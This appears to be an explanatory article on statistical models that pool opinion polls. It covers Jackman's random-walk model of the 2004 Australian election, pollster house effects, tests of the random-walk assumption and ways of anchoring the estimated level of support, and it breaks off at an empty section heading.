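The Kalman filter could also have produced these results without simulation. For any fixed value of ω, it can estimate the house effects too, by treating them as five more hidden quantities that stay constant. An analyst could run the filter for a hundred values of ω between 0 and 1 and average the results, weighting each by the likelihood of its ω. The uniform prior on the first day would have to be replaced with a wide normal one. Simulation is harder to avoid when a model has many unknown variances or errors that are not normal.

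### How support moved

The model estimates that the Coalition had 50.6% of the two-party-preferred vote on 29 August, the day Howard called the election, with a 95% interval from 48.2% to 52.6%. Support then rose to an estimated peak of 52.8% on 16 September and hardly moved afterwards. This gain of about two points is roughly as large as the Coalition's whole swing since the 2001 election, which was about 1.8 points based on the Australian Electoral Commission's state figures weighted by votes.

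The Coalition's support moved more in first preferences than in two-party-preferred terms. Its first-preference support was 43.5% on 18 June, fell to a low of 42.3% on 14 August, and had recovered to 44.0% by the time Howard called the election. The final result was 46.7%. Jackman reports a shift of over four points, measured from the August low. The gain from the day of the announcement was 2.7 points, not much more than the 2.1-point gain in two-party-preferred terms.

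Support was already rising when a bomb exploded outside the Australian embassy in Jakarta on 9 September and when the party leaders debated on 12 September. The Liberal and Labor campaign launches, on 26 and 29 September, came after the rise had ended, and Jackman concludes that they seem to have had no effect on the two-party-preferred vote. The model has no term for events, so it can only show that movements in support coincided with them, and it cannot separate the effect of the bombing from that of the debate three days later.

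The dates of the movements are also less exact than a daily chart suggests. A smoothed estimate uses later polls, so a sudden jump in support looks like a gradual rise that starts before the event. With one poll of 1,400 people a day and a volatility of 0.3 points, the smoothed estimate would show 28% of a jump three days before it happened and 44% the day before. Polls were scarcer before Howard called the election, which spreads a jump over more days. Jackman finds that the shift in first preferences began before that announcement. His evidence is a rise of 1.7 points in the two weeks before it, and some of that rise may have happened afterwards.

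The intervals for each day are narrower than those of any single poll. In the second-last week, when polls were frequent, they were at most 3.5 points wide, about what a fresh poll of 3,000 people every day would give. The interval for one of the ANU's daily samples of 685 would be 7.5 points wide. The intervals shrink towards zero in the last few days before the election because of the anchor, and Jackman warns against reading this as a benefit of pooling.

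The intervals are still wide compared with the 1.8 points that the smoother would give with one unbiased poll of 1,400 people a day and a volatility of 0.3 points. Most of the difference probably comes from uncertainty about the house effects.

### House effects in 2004

The table gives Jackman's estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative figure means that the pollster underestimated the Coalition.

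| Pollster | Two-party-preferred | First preferences |
|---|---|---|
| ACNielsen | −1.1 (−2.8 to 0.6) | 1.1 (−0.8 to 3.0) |
| ANU/ninemsn | −5.7 (−7.3 to −4.2) | −6.0 (−7.7 to −4.2) |
| Galaxy | 0.1 (−2.0 to 1.8) | 0.4 (−1.6 to 2.5) |
| Newspoll | −2.9 (−4.6 to −1.2) | −1.4 (−3.3 to 0.4) |
| Roy Morgan | −4.9 (−6.6 to −3.2) | −3.7 (−5.5 to −1.8) |
| Average of all five | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.2) | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.3) |
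| Average of the three telephone pollsters | −1.3 (−2.9 to 0.2) | −0.1 (−1.9 to 1.8) |

(The article's text gives Newspoll's two-party-preferred bias as 2.7 points rather than 2.9. The table is probably right, since −2.9 is the middle of the interval.)

The ANU's online poll had the largest bias, followed by Morgan's face-to-face poll, and the telephone polls had the smallest. The probability that the ANU poll was more biased than Morgan's face-to-face poll is 92%. Five pollsters are too few to tell whether the interview method caused these differences. The online poll was also the only one whose respondents selected themselves, and Jackman thinks its sampling and weighting may explain its poor performance.

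Part of the bias in the two-party-preferred figures comes from how the pollsters treated preferences. On average, the telephone pollsters were almost exactly right about first preferences, but 1.3 points too low for the Coalition after preferences. Galaxy, which had the smallest two-party-preferred bias, assumed that minor-party votes would flow as they had in 2001.

The intervals show how much the estimates depend on the anchor. If the errors in the five two-party-preferred estimates were independent, they would largely cancel in the average, and its interval would be about 1.5 points wide. It is actually 3.1 points wide, hardly narrower than the interval for a single pollster, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.8 between the errors. The polls therefore show fairly precisely how the pollsters differ from one another, but much less precisely how far the whole group was from the truth,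 because the only direct evidence on that is one result on the last day.

For the same reason, a pollster's last poll before the election matters a great deal to its estimated house effect. Newspoll's final poll had the Coalition on 50% with 2,500 respondents. Comparing that poll alone with the result gives a house effect of −2.7, with an interval from −4.7 to −0.8. Adding Newspoll's earlier polls and all the other pollsters' polls narrows the interval only to −4.6 to −1.2. Earlier polls can still change the estimate if they differ from the last one. Nielsen's final poll was 1.3 points too high for the Coalition, but its estimated house effect is −1.1 because its other polls tended to be too low.

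A constant bias does not affect the changes between a firm's polls, so the ANU's daily series still helped to track movement in the last four weeks. It could not help to establish the level of support, because its bias was unknown until the votes were counted.

### The 2007 election and faster computation

In a 2009 textbook, *Bayesian Analysis for the Social Sciences*, Jackman fitted the same kind of model to Labor's first preferences between the 2004 and 2007 elections. R Documentation's *Political opinion polls in Australia, 2004-07* describes the data, which are 239 polls from four firms. Morgan's telephone and face-to-face polls count as separate series, so there are again five house effects. The model has a value of latent support for each of the 1,142 days and fixes the first and last at the election results, 37.6% and 43.4%.

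The model has more than a thousand unknowns, and the general-purpose programs of 2009 needed several days to fit it, so Jackman wrote a special Gibbs sampler. Eight years later the statistician Peter Ellis repeated the analysis on an ordinary computer in about ten minutes, as freerangestats.info's *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017) reports. Ellis used Stan, a free program that needs only a description of the model. Its method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, calculates the direction in which the probability of the whole set of values rises or falls and moves all of them at once, and a few thousand rounds were enough.

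Ellis built the model in stages. With only the two election results, it took 30 minutes to fit. Adding 42 Nielsen polls cut this to under nine minutes, probably because the polls left the program fewer plausible paths to explore. The full model kept Jackman's priors except for the uniform prior on ω, which caused problems in Stan. Ellis replaced it with a normal distribution restricted to positive values.

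The two sets of house effects were nearly the same. In Jackman's version, Morgan's face-to-face polls overestimated Labor by 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.3, while the intervals for the other four series included zero. Since Ellis used the same polls and almost the same model, the agreement confirms the computation but doesn't test the assumptions. The intervals are about as wide as in 2004, although there were more than three times as many polls and two anchors. Over three years the random walk can move far from both election results, so the extra polls add little information about the level.

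Ellis tested one assumption in freerangestats.info's *Improving state-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017). The estimated track of Labor's support seemed too jagged to be real, and Ellis suspected that errors in the polls were showing up as changes in opinion. Doubling the sampling variance of every poll gave a smoother track and slightly larger house effects. The factor of two was a guess, but Ellis argued that it was better than the factor of one that everybody else uses. Ellis tried to estimate the factor from the polls but couldn't, because the model already had too many unknowns. Ellis later thought it would be better to add a fixed amount to the variance, since errors other than sampling error don't shrink as the sample grows.

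The same follow-up replaced the normal distribution of the daily shocks with one that allows occasional large jumps. This nearly doubled the running time and made no noticeable difference. Rewriting the code to process all days in one statement reduced the time for the simplest model from 30 minutes to 4.

### Running the model before an election

The model's main limitation is that it describes a campaign whose result is already known. Jackman acknowledges that the analysis "exploits the luxury of hindsight". The figure of 50.6% for 29 August, for example, depends on a vote that took place six weeks later, so nobody could have calculated it during the campaign. The narrow intervals are no evidence that the model would have predicted the result.

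To use the model during a campaign, an analyst has to make an assumption about the house effects. One is that they are all zero, though the results for Morgan and the ANU poll are evidence against this. Another is that the biases cancel out across pollsters. Jackman assumed this in a version of the paper written before the election, but later found that the data did not support it. Because the average bias was −2.8 points, this assumption would have put the Coalition at about 49.9% on election day, suggesting a tie in an election it won comfortably.

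Jackman preferred to carry the estimates from one election over to the next. Ellis did something similar before the 2019 election, in a model of Labor's two-party-preferred vote that used polls and results going back to 2007. According to freerangestats.info (2019), Morgan's polls had overestimated Labor by one or two points over that period. Jackman's figure for Morgan in 2004 was a 4.9-point underestimate of the Coalition, which is equivalent to overestimating Labor by the same amount. The bias was in the same direction, but an analyst who had kept correcting Morgan's polls by the 2004 figure would have subtracted about three points too many from Labor's vote.

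## The assumption that opinion follows a random walk

Jackman's model assumes that opinion follows a random walk, so a party that has gained ground for a month has no momentum, and a party at a record low has no tendency to recover. The model also assumes that the daily shocks have the same standard deviation whether or not a campaign is under way. The evidence contradicts some of these assumptions. How much this affects the estimate for a given day depends mainly on how close in time the nearest polls are.

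### How uncertainty grows with time

The variances of the daily shocks add up, so the change in support over h days has a standard deviation of ω × √h. With a daily volatility of 0.3 points, that is 1.6 points after 30 days and 3.0 points after 100. Even if today's support were known exactly, the 95% interval for support 100 days ahead would extend 5.9 points either side. Looking four times as far ahead doubles the uncertainty, which grows without limit. For a small party, the interval eventually includes negative shares. Many models therefore apply the random walk to the logit of support, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.

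A higher ω also makes the estimated track respond faster to changes in support, but it makes the track more jagged. Suppose a poll of 1,400 people comes out every day and support suddenly jumps. The filter takes about nine days to register half of the jump with ω at 0.1, three days with ω at 0.3, and one day with ω at 1.0. If support never moved, sampling error would still change the estimate by a typical 0.8 points a day with ω at 1.0, compared with 0.1 points with ω at 0.1.

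One value of ω may not suit every party or every month. Jennings and Wlezien (2015) found that support for smaller and older parties settles early and stays much more stable than support for larger and newer ones. According to *The Predictable Campaign* (Johnston 2016), support in US presidential races is by far the most volatile around the parties' nominating conventions. A constant ω is then too low for those weeks and too high for the rest of the year.

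### Polls that swing before predictable elections

The best-known objection to the random walk comes from US presidential elections. In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis led the polls by 17 points at one stage but lost by 8. Walter Mondale led by 4 points at one stage in 1984 and lost in a landslide. Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, contrast these swings with political scientists' success in predicting the results from information available beforehand.

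The swings conflict with the random walk assumption because forecasters knew their direction in advance. If opinion followed a random walk, no other information could improve on current support as a forecast of the result. A random walk can produce swings of this size if ω is high enough.

Gelman and King (1993), in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, studied over 67,000 responses from 49 polls in the 1988 campaign, along with poll results from 1952 to 1992. They argue that voters know little about the candidates early on, so their answers to pollsters are poorly informed. In their account, voters learn during the campaign where the candidates stand and end up with "enlightened preferences", choices that fit their ideology and party identification. Gelman and King admit they can show only that this explanation is consistent with the data. Some of the swings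 in the polls may also come from changes in who answers them.

Striking cases like 1988 are weak evidence on their own, because people remember the leads that collapsed. A better test uses all elections, including those in which an early lead held.

### What early polls say about the result

Wlezien and Erikson introduced such a test in 2002. Wlezien (2004), in *The Timeline of Presidential Election Campaigns*, describes the data, which cover 15 US elections from 1944 to 2000. The method takes all the polls from a given number of days before each election and fits a line that predicts the vote from them:

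vote = a + b × poll share

It then repeats this for every other day. If opinion follows a random walk, the slope b should be 1 at any distance from the election, and only the scatter around the line should grow with that distance. A slope below 1 means that leads tend to shrink. With a slope of 0.8, for example, a 10-point lead shrinks to 8 points on average.

Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, in *The “Timeline” Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics*, applied the method to 249 election campaigns in 45 countries. The slope averaged 0.91 over the last 200 days. Sampling error alone would bring the slope below 1, because part of an unusually good poll is luck. Wlezien and colleagues consider this effect negligible because support varies so much from party to party. However, their equation gives each party its own baseline, which removes the differences between parties, and those differences account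 for 86% of the variance in the polls. Sampling error makes up a larger share of the variance that remains, so it probably explains some of why the slope is below 1.

The random walk also implies that the extra squared error of earlier polls, compared with the final ones, is proportional to the number of days before the election. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien, in *Election Forecasting*, used over 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries to find how many days before an election the polls become worse than the final ones by a given amount. If opinion follows a random walk, every row in a column of the following table should imply the same ω.

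| Average error above that of the final polls | Presidential elections: days before the vote | Implied ω | Legislative elections: days before the vote | Implied ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 18 | 0.54 | 39 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 points | 57 | 0.45 | 137 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 points | 92 | 0.45 | over 200 | below 0.25 |

(Jennings and colleagues used the lower confidence limit of the average error, so the true values of ω are somewhat higher. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors.)

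In presidential elections, the errors grow roughly as the random walk predicts, and the implied ω is still 0.49 at 145 days. In legislative elections, the errors grow more slowly, as they would if support tended to return to a normal level.

If support in presidential races followed a random walk, adjusting early polls with a fitted line would not improve the forecasts, but it improves them a great deal. The typical error of the adjusted forecasts is 3.7 points on the last day and less than 1.5 points higher 200 days before the election. A random walk with ω at 0.45 would have raised the error to 7.4 points at 200 days. Jennings and colleagues fitted the lines to the same elections, which makes the adjusted forecasts look more accurate than they should, but the difference is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

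### Do voters return to their predispositions?

The main alternative to the random walk is mean reversion, in which support tends to return to a normal level after a disturbance. Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, tested the two ideas with surveys of more than 86,000 people during the US campaigns of 2000, 2004 and 2008.

They used a survey from the previous election to estimate how strongly race, religiosity, ideology, party identification and other characteristics predicted the vote. They then applied these weights to successive groups of about 600 voters interviewed during the new campaign. Since the weights came from an earlier election, the new campaign could not have influenced them. If campaigns bring voters back to their predispositions, the old weights should predict vote intentions better as the election approaches,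 and the coefficient on the prediction should rise towards 1.

The coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.79 in 2000, from 0.81 to 0.98 in 2004 and from 0.70 to 0.95 in 2008. The share of voters whose choice the model predicted correctly rose less, by between 2 and 5 percentage points. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the results support mean reversion "at least at the time scale of months", and more clearly for partisans than for independents. The results for independents were inconsistent. Their coefficient was flat in 2004, but in 2008 it rose more than that of either party's supporters.

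This is good evidence about individual voters but weaker evidence about the national vote share, which a pooling model tracks. If wavering Democrats and Republicans return to their parties in equal numbers, the old weights predict better even though the national share stays the same. The equation also has a separate intercept for each group of interviews, so the overall level of support could still follow a random walk.

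### British parties between elections

Fisher (2013), in *Predictable and unpredictable changes in party support*, did study national shares, comparing British polls from 20 months before an election with the result for 15 elections between 1950 and 2010. The changes from poll to result had a standard deviation of about 6 points for both major parties. Once errors in the final polls are allowed for, this corresponds to a daily volatility of a little over 0.2 points, close to the figures for legislative elections in the table. The changes were therefore about as large as a random walk would produce.

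The direction of these changes was partly predictable. Parties tended to recover from unusually low points and fall back from high ones. Governing parties also tended to recover before elections. The Conservatives' change over the 20 months was on average 8.7 points better when they were in government than in opposition, and Labour's was 6.6 points better.

Fisher's forecasting method predicts each party's vote from its current poll share and whether it is in government, with a separate equation for each number of days before the election. To test it, he left out each election in turn and predicted it from the others. He measured error as the percentage of voters who would have to switch parties to make the forecast correct. Twenty months before the election, the error was 9.0% for the raw polls and 5.7% for the method. At six months, it was 6.8% for the raw polls and 4.0% for the method.

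These figures come from equations based only on elections since 1974, so each was fitted to only eight or nine elections. With all elections since 1950 weighted equally, the error at 20 months was 7.5, and at 12 months the method did slightly worse than the raw polls. There are reasons to exclude the earlier period, such as the rise of the Liberals in 1974, but Fisher chose the later period partly because it gave better results. In October 2013, with the Conservatives seven points behind in the polls, he gave them an 85% chance of being the largest party at the 2015 election, in which they won a majority.

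### Short gaps and long gaps

One defence of the random walk is that pooling models mostly use it to connect polls a few days apart, and over such a short time a pull towards a normal level hardly matters. The blog post *A Non-random Walk Down Campaign Street* makes the related point that individual polls are noisy, so predictability generally shows only in a long series.

A calculation can test this reply. Suppose that support is mean-reverting, and half of any departure from its normal level disappears within 60 days on average. The daily shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which gives support a long-run standard deviation of 2.0 points around that level. An analyst who wrongly assumes a random walk and gets a poll of 1,400 people every day will have a typical error of 0.593 points in the estimate of current support. A filter that uses the correct model has an error of 0.586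 points, so the wrong assumption increases the error by about 1%.

Forecasts are another matter. The next table assumes that the analyst knows today's support exactly.

| Days ahead | Actual error of the random-walk forecast | Error of the best possible forecast | Error the random-walk model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.32 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
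| 200 | 2.66 | 1.98 | 4.24 |

At 200 days, the random-walk forecast has an error a third larger than necessary, and the model's uncertainty is far too large. The forecast does worse than these averages when support is far from normal. If a party is 4 points above its normal level, the random walk forecasts that it will stay there, but on average it will lose 2.7 points in 100 days.

The random walk also has the advantage that it can follow a curve of any shape. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) compares the random walk with two simpler models, one in which support is constant and one in which support follows a straight line. If support rises and then falls, the simpler models' estimates of polling bias include part of that movement.

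### Jumps and trends

Sometimes the analyst knows when opinion probably changed abruptly. Jackman later modelled the 2019 Australian election with 226 polls over 1,051 days, during which Scott Morrison replaced Malcolm Turnbull as prime minister. He allowed for a jump at the change of leader. On that day, the random walk becomes

α_t = α_(t−1) + γ + shock

where γ is the size of the jump, which the model estimates from the polls. Without this term, the smoother would blur the jump, and the jump would distort ω. If the true ω were 0.1 points, a single 4-point jump would raise the estimate for the whole 1,051 days to about 0.16.

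The size of a jump is hard to measure. With a poll of 1,400 people every day and ω at 0.3, the standard error of γ is about 0.9 points, so an analyst could not reliably distinguish a jump of less than 1.8 points from zero. The analyst also has to choose the dates of the jumps, and choosing them after looking at the polls may lead them to mistake a run of sampling errors for the effect of an event.

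Another change to the model adds a local trend, so that each day's support is the previous day's support plus a slope and a shock, and the slope itself can drift. This reduces the lag when a party gains steadily for weeks, but it makes long forecasts unreliable. Even if polls measured support perfectly, a slope estimated from 30 days of data with ω at 0.3 would have a standard error of 0.055 points a day. Over 100 days, that error alone grows to 5.5 points, nearly twice the uncertainty of the plain random walk. A trend model also forecasts that a rising party will keep rising, whereas Fisher found that parties at unusual highs tend to fall back.

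### A pull towards a forecast

A pull towards a normal level requires only a small change to the equation:

α_t = α_(t−1) + κ × (f − α_(t−1)) + shock

The normal level is f, and κ is the fraction of its distance from f that support recovers each day. *A stochastic differential equation approach* (2020) fits a similar mean-reverting model to polls for the British elections of 2017 and 2019. Choosing f is difficult because a past average can be badly wrong, as in 2017, when Labour gained nearly 20 points in the polls during the campaign, according to Jennings and colleagues.

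Forecasters of US elections often use a fundamentals forecast for f, but these forecasts disagree. Linzer (2012), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, recalls that before the 2008 election one forecast gave Barack Obama a 72% chance of winning, another had the race as a toss-up, and a third gave his opponent, John McCain, an 83% chance. Wang, in *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation*, argues that fundamentals are unnecessary because polls and an allowance for drift are enough to make a high-quality prediction.

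Erikson and Wlezien (2012) accept that early polls bear little resemblance to the final result and that campaigns tend to steer the vote towards the fundamentals. But in the model that Johnston attributes to them, the fundamentals themselves follow a random walk, and support also moves with short-term effects that fade. A burst of good publicity might wear off in weeks, while a lasting change in a candidate's reputation moves the level to which support returns. The model therefore allows for both predictable recoveries and occasional surprises. However, polls cannot show which kind of change has occurred until enough time has passed to see whether it fades.

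### Running the random walk backwards

A different solution keeps the random walk but starts it on election day. Linzer uses this design and credits a similar idea to a 2007 working paper by Aaron Strauss, *Florida or Ohio?*. Each day's support equals the next day's support plus a shock:

α_t ~ N(α_(t+1), ω²)

A random walk that runs backward in time produces the same estimates as one that runs forward, if the analyst assumes nothing in advance about opinion on the first or last day. The probability density of a normal shock depends only on the squared difference between consecutive days, (α_t − α_(t−1))², which is the same in either direction. Both models therefore give every possible path the same relative probability.

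The analyst can now include prior knowledge about the result directly, by giving support on election day a normal prior centred on the fundamentals forecast, with a variance that reflects the forecast's uncertainty. Adding the forecast to the forward model as an imaginary poll on election day would have the same effect. Jackman's anchor is the extreme case, with a variance of zero.

Suppose that the polls put a candidate on 51% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that ω is 0.3, and that the fundamentals point to 54% with a standard deviation of 3 points. Weighting the two by their precision gives these forecasts:

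| Days to the election | Weight on the polls | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 53.0% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 49% | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| 30 | 75% | 51.8% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 92% | 51.2% | 0.9 |

The forecast moves towards the polls as the election approaches, without the analyst having to set a schedule for the weights. The fundamentals affect the estimate of current support much less than they affect the forecast. At 100 days before the election, they raise the forecast for election day by 1.5 points but the estimate of current support by only 0.06. *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (2023), which uses a model based on Linzer's, describes the same pattern, with the prior pulling the estimated track most strongly near election day and less on earlier dates.

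The same design works for several parties at once. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* correlates the backward walks for different US states, so a change in one state also shifts the estimates for similar states.

### Linzer's test on the 2008 election

Linzer tested the backward walk on 1,731 state polls from the 2008 presidential campaign. The logit of Obama's support in a state is the sum of a state component and a national component, each of which follows its own backward random walk. The national component captures movements common to all states, which helps the model estimate support in states with few polls. It has to equal zero on election day. If Obama is polling below the forecast almost everywhere, the model therefore attributes much of the shortfall to the national component and forecasts that this part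 will disappear by election day. This happened in September 2008, when the model correctly forecast a recovery in Florida.

The prior for each state came from a national forecast based on economic growth, the president's approval rating and how long the incumbent party had been in office. Linzer adjusted each state's 2004 result by the predicted national change, with a correction for the candidates' home states. The priors were loose, with a standard deviation in a close state of about 8 points for the forecast available early in the year and 5.6 points for a later, more accurate one.

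Linzer reran the model every two weeks from July, using only the polls published by each date. The average error across states was 3.4 points for the early fundamentals forecast alone and 2.6 for the later one. With all the polls up to election day, the error fell to 1.4 points, and the forecasts for 27 states were within one point of the result. The model's forecast had the wrong winner only in Indiana, while the later fundamentals forecast was wrong about four states.

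Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks. Polls from four months before the election reduced the error of the early forecast by only 0.3 points. The fundamentals also contributed little to the final accuracy. Linzer tried replacing them with each state's average Democratic vote in the previous four elections. This was a much worse starting point, with an error of 4.2 points, but the error on election day was again 1.4 points. The prior matters for forecasts made months ahead, but a single election that Obama won comfortably is little evidence of how well it works for those forecasts.

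Estimated support in a state changed by less than half a point on 98% of days. If the daily changes were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.2 points. True opinion probably moved somewhat more, because smoothing removes part of the real variation.

The intervals were less successful than the forecasts. Until the last two weeks, the 90% intervals contained the result in 80% to 90% of states, but by election day the figure was below 80%. Linzer attributes this mainly to safe states with too few polls for errors to average out. The model also does not correct for house effects. More than 150 organisations published state polls in 2008, and half of them published only one or two, too few to estimate a firm's bias.

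## Estimating the bias of each pollster

Unlike many of the firms that polled US states in 2008, the main Australian pollsters publish enough polls for analysts to estimate their house effects. The bias of the group as a whole is harder to estimate because analysts have to add an assumption, and the usual assumptions can give answers several points apart.

### Where house effects come from

In *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters*, Gelman (2020) explains that professional pollsters disagree because response rates are below 10%, which leaves them with many choices to make, and they make different ones. If everyone responded, polling would be straightforward arithmetic.

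Some of the choices concern whom to interview and how. De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli point out in *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, a study of Italian polls, that a firm that calls only landlines in effect samples a different population from one that also calls mobile phones. Firms also differ in interview mode, in the wording and order of their questions, and in whether they first ask if the respondent will vote. Jackman adds the day and hour of the interview and the age, sex and ethnicity of the interviewers.

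Pollsters make other choices after the interviews. Many weight their samples by how respondents say they voted last time, which introduces an error if people misremember. Pollsters also decide how to treat undecided voters. Suppose 46% choose party A, 44% choose party B and 10% are undecided. A firm that drops the undecided voters reports 46/90 = 51.1% for A. A firm that asks them which way they lean, and finds that seven in ten lean towards B and the rest towards A, reports 49% for A.

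Firms keep most of these decisions secret, so researchers can rarely study them individually. Campbell and Lewis-Beck (2008), in *US presidential election forecasting*, describe them as a "bundle" whose combined effect is visible in the results. A house effect measures that combined effect and is not in itself evidence of a political motive. Gelman saw no reason to think that most of the biases in the 2020 US polls were political.

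### Why polls alone cannot fix the level of support

In Jackman's model, the expected result of a poll by pollster j on day t is α_t + δ_j, latent support plus the house effect. Add any constant c to support on every day and subtract it from every house effect:

(α_t + c) + (δ_j − c) = α_t + δ_j

Every poll has the same expected result as before, so the polls fit equally well. The random walk can't help either, because it depends only on daily changes, and those are also the same:

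(α_t + c) − (α_(t−1) + c) = α_t − α_(t−1)

If support of 50% with an average bias of zero fits the polls, support of 53% with an average bias of −3 points fits them equally well. More polls make the estimated differences between pollsters more precise, but they don't help determine the average bias. If two firms each publish ten polls of 1,400 people on the same days, the standard error of the difference between their house effects is about 0.6 points, but nothing in those 20 polls shows which firm is closer to the truth.

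Without the election result, the estimated level of support depends on the priors. Jackman gives each house effect a prior standard deviation of 7.5 points, so the average of five independent house effects has a standard deviation of 7.5/√5 = 3.4 points. The 95% interval for support would therefore extend at least 6.6 points either side of the estimate, however many polls there were. This is what Jackman means when he writes that the model "unravels" without an anchor.

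A tighter prior on the pollsters' biases narrows the interval without making it better founded. Gelman used a prior standard deviation of 1.5 points for the bias of each US pollster. With 30 pollsters, this implies a standard deviation of only 0.27 points for their average bias. Unless the model has a separate term for errors that all firms share, it therefore assumes that the industry's average bias is close to zero.

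The prior also pulls the estimates for firms with few polls towards zero. Suppose a firm's only poll has 1,000 respondents and is 4 points above the level that the other polls imply. With Gelman's prior, the estimated house effect is 1.9 points, because the model attributes the rest to sampling error. A small estimate can therefore mean that a firm is accurate or that it has published little. De Stefano and colleagues suggest the second explanation for Ipsos in 2006. This pull cannot explain why Tecnè had the smallest house effects in 2013, because it had published two to four times as many polls as its competitors.

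One extra equation is enough to determine c. The four common choices are:

| Remedy | Extra equation | What the analyst assumes | Usable before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor on the final result | α on election day = result | House effects are constant, and there is no sudden swing after the last polls | No |
| Anchor on the previous result | α at the start = previous result | Opinion just after an election equals the vote, and pollsters then keep the same biases | Yes |
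| Zero average | sum of all δ_j = 0 | Biases cancel out across pollsters | Yes |
| Past biases | δ_j = bias at earlier elections | Each pollster's bias persists from one election to the next | Yes, except for new pollsters |

### Assuming that the biases cancel

The zero-average rule is the easiest to apply. In the code that Mark the Ballot (2018) adapted from Jackman's, the first pollster's house effect is set to minus the sum of all the others. The version anchored to an election result omits this line because the result already provides the one extra equation needed.

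Suppose that true support is 52% and that three pollsters have biases of −3, −2 and +1. Ignore sampling error.

| Pollster | Average poll result | True bias | Bias under the zero-average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | −3 | −1.7 |
| B | 50 | −2 | −0.7 |
| C | 53 | +1 | +2.3 |
| Average | 50.7 | −1.3 | 0 |

The rule puts support at 50.7%, which is 1.3 points too low, and every estimated bias is 1.3 points too high. The differences between pollsters are still right, since A remains 4 points below C. But the rule makes C, the most accurate pollster, look like the worst. Gelman warned readers not to use estimated house effects to rate pollsters, because the estimates were noisy and applied to only one campaign. The example shows that even estimates without noise could rank the pollsters wrongly.

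The rule shifts the estimated level of support by a constant amount, so it doesn't distort changes over time but can mislead readers about who is ahead. In 2004 it would have put the Coalition at 49.9%, nearly a tie, in an election the Coalition won.

The answer also depends on which pollsters the average includes. If the rule had covered only the three telephone pollsters in 2004, whose average bias was −1.3, it would have put the Coalition clearly ahead, at 51.4%. But to choose those three, an analyst would have needed to know in advance that the other two were less reliable.

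In its model for the next Australian election, Mark the Ballot's *Bayesian Aggregation* sets the median house effect to zero instead of the mean, an assumption it calls "somewhat ad hoc". One or two extreme pollsters then have little influence on the estimated level of support. This helps if those pollsters are wrong, but it hurts in the example, where the median bias of −2 lowers the estimate to 50.0%. For the five pollsters of 2004, the median bias was −2.9, and using the median instead of the mean would have made almost no difference.

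### Anchoring on an election

An anchor replaces the assumption about the average with evidence from a real vote. The final result is the better anchor for studying a past campaign, because the last polls are numerous and close to it in time. However, the model may then treat a last-minute swing as bias. After the polls badly underestimated the Conservatives in the British election of 2015, the *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* found that late swing could explain at most about one point of the error in the Conservative lead.

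During a campaign, only the previous result is available as an anchor. Mark Graph's *Three anchored models* (2019), published on his blog Mark the Ballot, compares the possible anchors for the Australian polls between the elections of July 2016 and May 2019. The models anchored on the 2016 and 2019 results produced lines of almost the same shape, 1.4 points apart, because the two elections give different values for the constant c from the proof. The polls collectively underestimated the Coalition by 1.7 points just after the 2016 election and by 3.1 points at the 2019 election.

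Before the 2019 vote, Graph assumed that the house effects of a core group of pollsters averaged zero. His final estimate under this assumption was about 48.4% for the Coalition, which won 51.5%. Adding back the initial 1.7 points would have given 50.1%, a near tie. Graph did not add them because he had seen analysts who anchored on the previous election predict worse than those who assumed that the biases cancelled. He also expected pollsters to recalibrate their methods after each election, which would make the earlier error irrelevant.

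When Graph tried the anchored version, a zero-centred prior on the house effects kept pulling the line back towards the middle of the polls, so he replaced it with a flat prior between −6 and +6 points.

Voters may also change their minds about a government soon after they elect it. Armarium Interreta's *Anchoring, Honeymoons, and Voting Intention in the 2016* (2021) found that Australian governments poll on average about one point above their election result in the following weeks. An analyst who anchors on that result will treat the whole rise in support as polling error and subtract it from the polls until the next election. After Kevin Rudd's Labor Party won about 53% of the two-party-preferred vote in 2007, its polling rose above 60%. A model anchored on the 2007 result would probably have predicted over 53% for the Coalition in 2010, when it won 49.9%.

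The same post proposes correcting the zero-average rule by replacing zero with an average bias predicted from the size of the government's honeymoon in the polls. Across 12 elections, governments with unusually large honeymoons tended to do worse at the next election than the final polls suggested, and the size of the honeymoon explained 40% of the variance in the final polling error. For each election, the method estimates this relationship only from earlier elections.

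| Election | Coalition, average of final polls | Coalition, honeymoon-adjusted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| 2010 | 48.5 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| 2013 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| 2016 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| 2019 | 48.6 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Average error | 1.2 | 0.5 | |

More than half of the improvement comes from 2019, the election that prompted the exercise, and in 2010 the adjusted figure puts the wrong side ahead. The method also needs polls within two weeks of the previous election. The first poll after the 2019 election came 70 days later, and by that point in a term the honeymoon explains only 18% of the variance, which is not statistically significant.

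A modeller could instead anchor the estimates to a trusted pollster. YouGov published nine Australian polls in 2017 that were up to 3 points better for the Coalition than other firms' polls, and most commentators dismissed them. Mark the Ballot shows that a model centred on those nine polls would have ended at 51.3% for the Coalition in 2019, almost exactly right. But Graph chose YouGov after seeing the result. Armarium Interreta adds that YouGov's first-preference figures implied a Coalition loss even with the correct preference flows, so its two-party-preferred figures were partly right by accident.

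### Correcting for past biases

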